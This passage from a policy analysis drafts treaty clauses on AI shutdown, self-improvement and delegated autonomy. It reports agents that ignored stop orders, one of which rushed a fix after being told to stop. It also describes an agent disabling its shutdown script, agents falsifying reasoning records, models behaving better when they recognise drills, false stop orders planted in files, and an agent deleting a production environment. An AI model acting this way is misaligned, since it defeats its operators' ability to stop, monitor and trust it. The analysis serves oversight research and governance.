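*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on that question. The study inserted a stop order at different points in recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work, then recorded what the model did next. It tested seven models on six kinds of order in 150 tasks or sessions, with 63,000 trials in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm whether an order came from the operator, so they had less reason to suspect a trick.

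The models usually stopped. On average, they failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of coding tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

Before adding the signature check, the researchers ran a smaller version in which the stop order arrived as plain text. They also hid false stop orders in files the agents read while working, to see which models would wrongly obey them. The results for the command-line tasks were as follows.

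| Model | Did not comply with a real order it could check | Did not comply with a real order it could not check | Obeyed a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
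| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's rate of apparent resistance to shutdown fell from 23% to zero once it could check that the order was authentic. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion. A model that obeys any text telling it to stop is also unsafe, because an attacker could halt a hospital's software with a sentence in a spreadsheet. A treaty clause on resistance should therefore refer to an authenticated order to shut down.

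On the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after an authentication check had confirmed that the order was real. To explain themselves, some models put the task first and others said they had nearly finished. When told that it had used 95% of its computing budget and must stop at once, Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In about half of the non-compliant replies on the coding tasks, the model gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues warn that the stated reasons do not establish what drove the behaviour.

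### The same log, read twice

Suppose investigators recover the log of an agent that received a stop order while translating a company's files. The log shows that the agent opened the shutdown script, renamed it so that it would not run, and finished translating the files. A government trying to establish a breach would call this sabotage, because the agent found the shutdown script and disabled it. The developer's lawyers would point to the user's instruction to finish every file whatever happened, and argue that the agent had misunderstood which instruction took priority.

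Both readings fit the log. The agent's recorded reasoning might help, but the agent may have recorded none or, like some of OpenAI's agents in case 5, falsified part of the record. If the treaty depended on the word "subverts", a tribunal would have to choose between the readings, and each government would probably favour the one that suited it.

A behavioural test avoids that choice by checking whether an authorised person gave a stop order and whether the system had stopped by the deadline. In the translation case, the order was given and the system had not stopped in time, whichever reading is right. Either way, the company would have to fix the problem by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, or moving the off switch to a place the agent cannot reach. Moving the switch is usually best, because a switch that cuts the power to a server works whatever the agent does.

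Because the test ignores purpose, it treats a frozen server and a scheming agent alike. This is acceptable for a duty to keep systems stoppable, since an operator should be able to stop a frozen system too. It would be less acceptable in a definition of loss of control, which needs further conditions to exclude ordinary faults.

The test also has a gap, because it begins with an order to shut down. An agent that hid its activity, or convinced its operator that nothing was wrong, might never receive one. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their trials would count such an agent as fully compliant. In case 5, nobody gave an order for eight days after the break-in. A clause can partly fix this by also covering unauthorised changes to the off switch or the monitoring logs, as limb C of S. 2938 does for safety constraints. Investigators can establish that a file changed, and that nobody with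 authority changed it, without asking why.

### A duty that inspectors can measure

A clause on these lines might read:

> Each Party shall ensure that, for every covered AI system operating in its jurisdiction:
>
> (a) a named person can at any hour order the system to stop, and does so when the competent national authority requires it;
>
> (b) an authenticated order from that person halts, within 15 minutes, every instance under the operator's control and every process those instances have started on the operator's computers;
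>
> (c) such orders take full effect in at least 99% of unannounced drills, which an independent body selects and records; and
>
> (d) the operator reports any change to the stopping mechanism or the monitoring logs not made by an authorised person.
>
> If an authorised order given outside a drill has not taken full effect within one hour, the Party shall notify the other Parties within 24 hours.

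The 15-minute and 99% figures are placeholders. Negotiators could set shorter times for trading systems or for agents with network access. The definition of "covered" would need a threshold of general ability, as in the clause on replication, or the duty would apply to every chatbot.

Paragraph (a) deals with an operator who will not stop a system, but only if the operator is a private company. When a government runs the system, the authority that could require a stop belongs to that same government, and other states can do little except complain of a breach. Paragraph (b) covers a system that nobody can stop, for whatever reason, including one that resists.

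Sumner's agents in case 4 would easily meet this standard. The failed recall in case 8 would trigger notification after an hour, if the government admitted giving the order. The clause cannot apply in case 9 because the copies have no operator who could receive an inspector or give an order, so the clause on replication has to cover them.

### How many drills are enough

Suppose a company claims that its stop order works at least 99% of the time, and it succeeds in all 100 drills. A system with a 1% chance of failing each drill would still pass all 100 about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.366). At the usual 95% confidence level, the drills support only a claim that the stop order works at least about 97% of the time.

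To support the 99% claim with 95% confidence, the company must run enough drills that a system with a success rate of 99% or less would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. For *n* drills, this means 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> must be no more than 0.05, so the company needs at least 299 drills without a failure. A claim of 99.9% would take 2,995 drills.

A rule that allowed no failures in 299 drills could reject good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 drills is ten times better than the clause requires, but it would still have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299. The treaty could instead accept one failure in 473 drills or two in 628, which would support the same claim. Under the 473-drill rule, the same system's chance of failing the test drops to about one in twelve. The operator would have to choose the number of drills in advance and report every one. Otherwise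 it could keep running drills until it had a long enough run of successes.

The words "every instance" make the standard much stricter than it looks. If 64 agents each stop 99% of the time, independently, the whole group stops in only 53% of drills. For 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the Hugging Face incident, to all stop in 99% of drills, each could fail only about once in 120,000 attempts. No plausible amount of training could demonstrate that for agents that stop voluntarily. In practice, an operator would need a single mechanism that shuts them all down together, which the treaty should probably encourage.

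The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict another. Three hundred drills on the same task with the same wording are closer to one drill repeated 300 times than to 300 independent drills. Biyani and colleagues allowed for this by grouping trials by task when calculating their margins of error. If an operator ran ten drills on each of 30 tasks, and all ten always came out the same way, the 300 drills would contain no more information than 30, and a perfect score would support a claim of only about 90%.

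For the same reason, operators should not choose their own drills. Qwen 3.8 27B complied with 99.1% of stop orders on the coding tasks but only 88.3% on the command-line tasks. A company that chose its own tasks could test only on coding and truthfully report the higher figure.

### Why a drill may not predict an emergency

Even 299 well-chosen drills show only how a system behaves in drills. Uuk and colleagues found no study of loss of control whose results they could confidently extend to real use. They warn that tests in constrained environments may not predict behaviour outside them.

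One reason is that a model may recognise the drill and behave better than usual. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. On the two sets of standard tasks, the average estimate was above 90% even before the stop order appeared. On the recorded developer sessions, it rose from 43% to 79% once the order appeared, close to the 81% the same two models gave transcripts of genuine use. Drills based on real work are therefore harder to spot, at least for those two models, though the model under test might notice things they missed.

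The agents in these trials were continuing work that somebody had given them, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training. Such an agent might have a stronger reason to avoid being stopped, and it could comply with every drill and resist only when it mattered. No number of successful drills would reveal this, because none would show how the agent behaves when resistance matters.

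People behave differently in emergencies too. In a drill, somebody has already decided to order the stop, but in a real incident the staff may spend hours arguing about whether the alarm is genuine, or the person with authority may be unreachable. An unannounced drill could test some of this by starting with a suspicious log entry and measuring how long the staff take to order a stop. Operators would dislike such drills because some would interrupt service to paying customers.

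Drills are still worth requiring. A system that fails a drill probably won't stop in an emergency, and drills would expose the broken switches and missing passwords that are likely to cause most failures. But a government should not treat a pass as proof that control is secure, and the treaty should require new drills whenever the operator changes the model or the software around it.

### Systems that are unsafe to stop at once

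Some systems cannot safely stop within 15 minutes. Cutting off an AI system that adjusts ventilators in an intensive care unit could kill patients, and a grid controller that halts without warning could cause a blackout. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem allows for such cases by requiring shutdown only in specified circumstances, because the right behaviour may vary by situation.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is sensible, but it would be weak treaty language because an operator that did not want to shut down a system could always cite some risk of disruption.

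A better clause would separate the AI system from the equipment it controls. The ventilators have to keep working, but within the time limit the operator could hand control of them to a nurse or to a simple program with fixed settings. The clause could define a stop for these systems as the moment when the AI can no longer affect the equipment and the equipment has reached a safe condition that the operator described in advance. The drills would then test the handover as well as the stop.

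If a handover takes longer than 15 minutes, the operator could apply for a longer limit and publish the reason. An independent body would need to approve the longer limit, preferably before the system went into service, because it would be difficult to refuse a hospital or power company that already depended on the system. Some operators would have no safe condition to describe because they had not kept a manual alternative. They could not meet the clause at any time limit, and a stopping rule cannot fix their dependence on AI controllers.

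## Wording a clause on uncontrolled self-improvement

A clause on self-improvement has to separate something dangerous from practices that frontier AI companies depend on every day. A developer can recognise that an AI agent is behaving abnormally when it copies itself onto a stranger's server or keeps working after an authorised person has told it to stop. But improving AI systems is part of the ordinary work that AI does at these companies, where it writes software, generates training data and grades the answers of models still in training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies.

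### Three activities with one name

The term "self-improvement" covers at least three activities. The most literal is a model changing its own weights. An agent with access to its weights and to training software could prepare examples, train itself on them and switch to the new version. Most models cannot do this in normal use because their weights stay fixed after training. But a ban on models changing their own weights would also cover simple software, such as a spam filter that retrains every night on the messages its users mark as junk, without anyone approving each new version.

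A model can also help to build its successor by writing code for the training run, filtering the data or suggesting experiments. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the new model attempts tasks many thousands of times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader is another AI model, each score it gives influences what the successor learns. People choose the grader and write its instructions, but they read few of the scores. The older model does not change, so "improving itself" is a poor description of this process.

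The third activity is a fully automated research loop, in which AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments, train a successor and hand the work over to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He writes that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

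People mainly fear the loop. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each model does more of the work than the last, so the next one arrives sooner and people have less time to check that it is safe before it starts on its own successor. But a company could move from AI assistance to a closed loop in small steps, without anyone deciding at a particular moment to close it.

### The improving half of the Beijing line

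The Beijing line requires "explicit human approval and assistance" for an AI system to improve itself, as it does for copying. It also applies to a model that builds its successor, because it covers new systems of similar or greater ability. What it prohibits depends on how much a person can approve at once.

If approving a training run at the start counts as approving everything that happens in it, the clause permits all current practice. It would still permit a company's methods as AI took over more of the work, until people neither approved the runs at the start nor helped with them.

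If the clause required separate human approval for each improvement, AI companies would already be in breach. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitoring system checked the actions before the agents carried them out, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. Approving every decision, at ten seconds each, would have taken more than 17,000 people working full time.

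The version on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website applies only to systems that can "significantly" improve themselves. That excludes the spam filter, but a treaty would need a way to measure whether an improvement is significant.

### Candidate thresholds

One option is to measure the share of research that AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates each kind of work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and no area had reached AL5.

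The index has no built-in danger level, so negotiators would have to choose one. By August, Anthropic had crossed a 25% threshold but not a 50% one. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To speed research up more than that, AI would also have to save time on the work that people still lead. A treaty that counted only the work AI leads would miss those time savings.

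Another option is to measure the pace of progress. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

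METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

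METR's caveats matter for a legal threshold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to tests than its competitors do.

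It also matters whether the treaty counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes, because "the pace of progress has doubled" could be true when "AI has doubled the pace of progress" is not. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's share of the increase is 80% of the old pace, so AI alone would have made research 1.8 times as fast. The total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI's part amounted to a doubling.

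The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI can revise these levels on its own, so a treaty should spell out any level it adopts instead of referring to the company's document.

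Anthropic's figures suggest that it has probably passed an equivalent of the High level. In informal polls, staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if code quality had not fallen, but some of his colleagues disagree. The time-based sign of Critical requires a fivefold speed-up, well above even METR's high figure of three.

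The table applies each threshold to Anthropic's figures for August to October 2026.

| Threshold | Relevant figure | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every step | Over a billion agent decisions in a month; about 50 urgent cases a week sent to people | Yes |
| A person approves each training run | People still direct the research | Apparently not |
| AI leads a quarter of the research | 26% | Yes, barely |
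| AI leads half of the research | 26% | No |
| The pace of progress has doubled | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Too close to call |
| AI has doubled the pace | About 1.8 times, if its share is 80% | Probably not, but uncertain |
| OpenAI's High level | Large but poorly measured gains in productivity | Probably |
| OpenAI's Critical level (time-based sign) | About 2 times, against the 5 required | No |

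Governments could cite the same company's figures to argue either that uncontrolled self-improvement had begun or that it was still some way off. Even perfect data would not fully resolve this disagreement, because the thresholds measure different things.

### Who holds the figures

The data are far from perfect, and most come from the companies themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for measuring automation and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and coarse to indicate much about the overall risk.

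Anthropic's August report shows why a treaty could not rely on what companies publish. The public version described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

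METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been passed already. Friendly experts with a shared interest in safety could not settle whether a company had crossed its own threshold, and rival governments would find it harder to settle such a question.

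Outside access helps only up to a point. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster.

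That is a good reason, and it would apply more strongly between states. A country that proved it was accelerating might have to show a rival how it was doing so. A treaty would probably need an inspection body that could see the evidence but publish only its finding, and governments would have to trust a number they could not check.

### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that governments try to coordinate globally. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that the global talks might include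 a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, but the limit had no number or unit.

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the speed limit into a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. A waiting period is easier to put into a treaty than a speed limit, because inspectors can check a date and a log of who used the model for what. The drafter would still have to define how large a gain counts as significant.

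That detail could decide whether the rule has any effect. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If each one counted as significantly more capable, a 60-day wait would often have kept a new model out of research until its successor was nearly ready. But the wait might never have started if the company could describe each model as a minor update.

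Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could become longer over time. Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) notes that the company may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. The exemption is sensible because the wait is meant for that work, but a company could easily relabel other research to qualify. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its safety and also makes it more useful for building other models.

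The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He assumes that six more generations would separate the start of runaway improvement from the point where the company can no longer stop it, and that nothing else advances during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be smaller, because the company could keep using the previous model for research during each wait. Häggström thinks that Anthropic should stop unilaterally. Amodei had already argued that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

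Several other proposals would measure self-improvement without limiting it. An OpenAI blueprint, examined in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would assign the measurement to the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the federal standards agency NIST track these capabilities. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, is the most specific about timing. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on automated research, using figures that auditors could check, and would report any material change within four business days. A civil-society statement hosted by AI Safety Connect in September calls for a common threshold that independent bodies verify, which would at least stop each company from choosing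 its own.

Others want a stricter rule. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) supports UN human rights chief Volker Türk's call for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Both proposals aim more directly at catastrophe than a waiting period does. But a treaty would need a test for when self-improvement is safe, or for when a system is too powerful, so its drafters would again have to define control.

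### Approval without understanding

Most of these wordings assume that self-improvement is controlled as long as people approve it. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way of grading a model during training and writes 4,000 lines of code to implement it. The engineer in charge runs the tests, which all pass, and approves the change, but she could not explain why it works or what else the model might learn from it.

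The clause is satisfied on a formal reading of "human approval", since a person with authority said yes. Her approval provided some protection, because she would have refused if the tests had failed, but none against a fault that the tests did not cover.

People often approve work that they cannot evaluate. A health minister who licenses a vaccine has usually not checked the statistics, and nobody calls the vaccine uncontrolled, but the minister relies on officials who did check them and can answer questions. The engineer may have no such person to rely on. She might ask a second AI model to review the code, but her approval would then depend on one model's review of another's work.

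A clause requiring the approver to understand the change fully would prohibit too much. Nobody fully understands how a large model's weights produce its answers, even when people designed all of the training. Engineers already judge models largely by how they behave in tests.

Testing also let Sumner accept the Bun port (case 4) without reading all the code. The old version of Bun already worked, so he could check whether the translation did the same things. The engineer lacks this advantage with a new frontier model, because no earlier version shows how it should behave in every situation, particularly where it is supposed to be more capable.

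So the clause should require that an identifiable person, who need not be the approver, be able to explain what the change is for, what the new grading rewards, which results would show that something had gone wrong, and how to return to the previous version. An inspector can question that person. If nobody at the company can answer, the approval should not count, however senior the person who signed it.

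Approval also means little if the approver cannot realistically refuse. A reviewer who has 300 changes to sign in a morning, and a manager waiting for the training run to start, will approve nearly all of them. An inspector could check how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they refuse, though a low refusal rate might also mean that the proposals were good.

### A clause on the process

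A version that regulates how companies build models might read:

> No Party shall permit a developer to start a covered training run until a named person with authority to refuse it has reviewed the plan and signed a record that identifies (a) the purpose of the run and the abilities it is expected to improve; (b) the parts of the code, training data and grading that AI systems produced, and how people checked them; (c) a person who can explain each of those parts to an inspector; and (d) the results that would require the developer to stop the run. The developer shall not use the resulting model in research to make AI more capable until 60 days after the run ends, or until an independent body has reviewed its safety tests, whichever is later.

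"Covered" would need a threshold, probably based on computing power, so that the clause left out the spam filter and most university research. None of the ten test cases involves a research loop that has escaped its developers' control, so the cases can show only whether the draft covers too much. The draft correctly leaves out case 4, because Sumner's agents rewrote a toolkit and did not start a training run.

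The most damaging objection is that the review would become a formality. As AI did more of the research, the plans would grow longer and harder to follow, and the reviewers would increasingly rely on AI-written summaries. A company could have a complete set of signed records without any real human control. This would arguably be worse than no clause, because the records would reassure other governments.

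Inspectors can test for this in much the same way as they can test an off switch. An independent body could insert a known flaw into some of the plans, such as a grading rule that rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, and record how many the reviewers catch before any run begins. Reviewers would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of such flaws, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 0.05. If they failed, the developer would have to slow down or simplify its plans until reviewers could pass the test.

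This reply is only partly convincing. People can plant only flaws they have thought of, and a very capable model's mistakes or sabotage might look quite different. The test would expose a reviewer who signs everything, but it couldn't show that a careful reviewer understands enough.

A second weakness is that much of the improvement happens outside large training runs. Researchers can find a better training method in hundreds of small experiments, each well below the threshold, and use a large run only to apply it. They can also make an agent more capable without training, by giving it better tools or more time to work. The 60-day wait at the end of the clause partly covers this, because it also keeps the newest model out of the small experiments. A developer could still avoid the clause by continuing one run indefinitely and calling each new version a checkpoint. The treaty should therefore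 treat any substantial change to the plan as a new run and start the wait whenever a version goes into use.

American constitutional law might also limit what the United States could accept. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights, and that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint (a ban on speech before it takes place). The process clause is probably easier to defend because it restricts running computers, not publishing results. A developer might still argue that a training run is part of its research and that the government cannot require permission for it in advance.

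### A clause on the rate of progress

The alternative is to leave the developer's methods alone and regulate how fast its models improve:

> If the independent body finds that a frontier developer's most capable models, whether or not released, have improved over the previous 12 months at more than twice the baseline rate:
>
> (a) the Party concerned shall notify the other Parties within four working days; and
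>
> (b) the developer shall not use any newer model in research to make AI more capable until the body has reviewed that model's safety tests.
>
> An annex shall set the index, the baseline period and the method of calculation.

This draft applies regardless of what caused the acceleration, because METR could only guess at AI's share even after 11 weeks inside a company. It includes unreleased models because leaving them out can lower the estimate. Infobae reports that an earlier estimate of 1.7, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's released models, was lower than METR's 1.9 because it left out new models the company had not released. The word "frontier" keeps the clause from applying to a small company that is improving quickly only because it is catching up.

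Critics of this draft could say that speed is a poor measure of control. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A company whose staff made a similar discovery could trigger the clause while keeping full control of its research. Another company could hand all its research to AI without triggering the clause if it still progressed at the ordinary rate, perhaps because it had little computing power.

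The first half of this objection has a fair answer, because faster progress leaves less time for safety testing whatever the cause, and the draft requires the developer only to finish the testing. A company that had made an honest discovery would be delayed by some weeks. A rate clause can't adequately address the second half, so the process clause would still be necessary.

The parties would also have to agree on a method, because with METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, a different but respectable analysis could move a developer across the line. The annex would fix the method before anyone knew whom it favoured, and the method would not have to be the best one to be usable. But a developer that knew the index could avoid a finding by neglecting the skills it tested, so the independent body would need to change some of the tests without notice.

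The harder problem is delay, since METR published its finding in November 2026, about a year after the acceleration began, and the uncertainty was still large. A shorter measuring period would give an earlier but much less reliable answer. If new models arrive at a steady rate and their scores scatter around a straight line, cutting the period from a year to three months makes the margin of error on the slope about eight times as large, which is too large for the index to distinguish a doubling from ordinary variation.

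A prohibition could not rest on such a figure, because a state might be in breach for months before anyone could know. The figure would work better for a duty to notify, because the independent body could issue a provisional finding after six months and correct it later, though this would lead to some unnecessary calls. Even six months may be too slow if a company can train three new models between July and October, so the parties would still depend on the 60-day wait to keep each model from starting work on the next.

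## Separating loss of control from software failure and delegated autonomy

The clauses on replication, shutdown and self-improvement describe events that inspectors can check, but such an event does not prove that people have lost control. A shutdown drill can fail because an agent has disabled its off switch or because a server has frozen. A company can exceed a limit on the rate of progress while its staff direct every experiment. To define loss of control, a drafter has to add qualifiers, which are conditions that exclude cases the definition should not cover.

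Four qualifiers are worth considering:

- Origin: the condition arises from the system's own actions, not from a person's order.
- Authorisation: nobody with authority permitted it.
- Recoverability: people cannot regain control within a set time.
- Severity: the harm done or threatened passes a threshold.

Origin and authorisation mainly exclude misuse and delegated autonomy, while recoverability and severity mainly exclude ordinary software failure.

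### Origin

An origin qualifier limits the definition to conditions that arise from what the system does by itself. It excludes the case of a criminal who orders an agent to spread through a company's network. The agent is his tool, and finding him is a matter for the police. The qualifier also excludes the hostile state in case 7, whose officials direct the stolen model.

Loss of control is hard to separate from delegated autonomy because almost everything an agent does begins with somebody's instruction. OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test before they broke into Hugging Face. The minister in case 8 ordered the release of an agent that later spread into hospitals in neutral countries. A government could argue that both events arose from an order. The treaty could treat conduct as delegated only if someone ordered that particular conduct, so an order to attack an enemy's network would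 not cover a hospital in a neutral country. But the minister had let the agent choose its own targets, and her lawyers would argue that her order therefore covered the hospitals.

The qualifier would also exclude a system that its developer had deliberately trained to ignore stop orders, even though nobody could stop it.

Investigators would look in the operator's records for proof of what people told the system to do. Without those records, they would have to infer the instructions from the system's outward behavior. *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on 14 expert interviews, recommends looking for agents that do far more than a task requires, or that use state-level skills for a trivial objective. Nonstop activity is a weaker sign because people can easily mimic it. These patterns suggest that an AI system did the work, but a criminal using a capable agent could produce them too. Nobody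 has tested them on a confirmed loss of control because no case has been confirmed.

The cause of a failure can remain in dispute even when a company has all the records. In March 2026, Amazon's online shop had a series of failures after the company made its own coding agent mandatory for most of its engineers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but that Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

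Origin would work better as an exception that somebody has to prove. The definition could presume that nobody was directing a system unless a party named a person who was, and that person showed they could stop it. In case 9, the government could then notify others before its investigators had ruled out a hidden criminal. If a state's intelligence service was secretly running the copies, the state could stay silent, and its neighbours would mistake the covert operation for a loss of control. That mistake is tolerable as long as the only consequence is a duty to notify.

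### Authorisation and blanket permission

Authorisation is a stricter test than the existence of an order, because a thief can give an agent an order without having the right to. The authorisation test excludes Sumner's project in case 4, where the person in charge set the agents to work and accepted the result. Authorisation is also easier to check than origin, because an inspector can tell the operator to produce the permission.

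If a treaty excluded authorised conduct, an operator could avoid it by writing a permission that covers everything. A company's terms of service could authorise the agent to take any step it considers useful for its task, which might include turning off its logs or training a successor. Any loss of control over that agent would then count as delegated autonomy. A ministry could do the same for all state systems by decree. The exclusion would give the most protection to operators who had thought least about what their agents might do.

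Technical access raises the same problem without any legal text. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine bug to fix. *Signals in the Noise* recounts that it chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent's account evidently allowed it to delete the environment, but probably nobody had decided that fixing the bug was worth an outage. If access counts as permission, the authorisation qualifier excludes from the definition everything an agent can do without bypassing access controls.

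Legislatures have long had a similar problem with government agencies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them, and that they may drift from their original goals. Administrative law therefore has rules on when a legislature can delegate, what it can delegate, and which procedures keep the agency to its purpose. In the United States, for instance, the Supreme Court has required since 1928 that Congress give an "intelligible principle" to whoever receives its power. In 1935 the court struck down a law that let the president approve codes of conduct for whole industries with hardly any guidance. It then upheld nearly every delegation for decades, so a general principle against blanket permission may not prevent much. A treaty would need a more exact rule, such as this one:

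> A permission counts only if:
>
> (a) a named person with authority over the system expressly gave it in advance, for stated actions, on stated computers and within a stated limit;
>
> (b) that person had received a written account of what could go wrong; and
>
> (c) that person can withdraw it at any time, and the system then ends the permitted actions within 15 minutes.
>
> A permission lapses after 90 days unless the person expressly renews it.

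The rule requiring specific permission needs to apply only to what the three clauses cover, namely making copies, changing the stopping mechanism or the logs, and starting a large training run. Requiring permission for everything agents did would be a heavy burden. Sumner would have needed a stated limit on the number of agents, but not permission for each line of code. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that companies give a system only the permissions its task requires.

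They also warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more, which is one reason to require a written account of the risks. A case from South Korea shows a more mundane reason. In May 2026, Starbucks launched a "Tank Day" promotion there on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that reportedly came from an AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process. Chin and colleagues report that some signed without opening the attachments, and that the slogan was added later without anyone sending it for approval. An inspector could have established both facts from the company's email system, without judging how well anyone understood the campaign.

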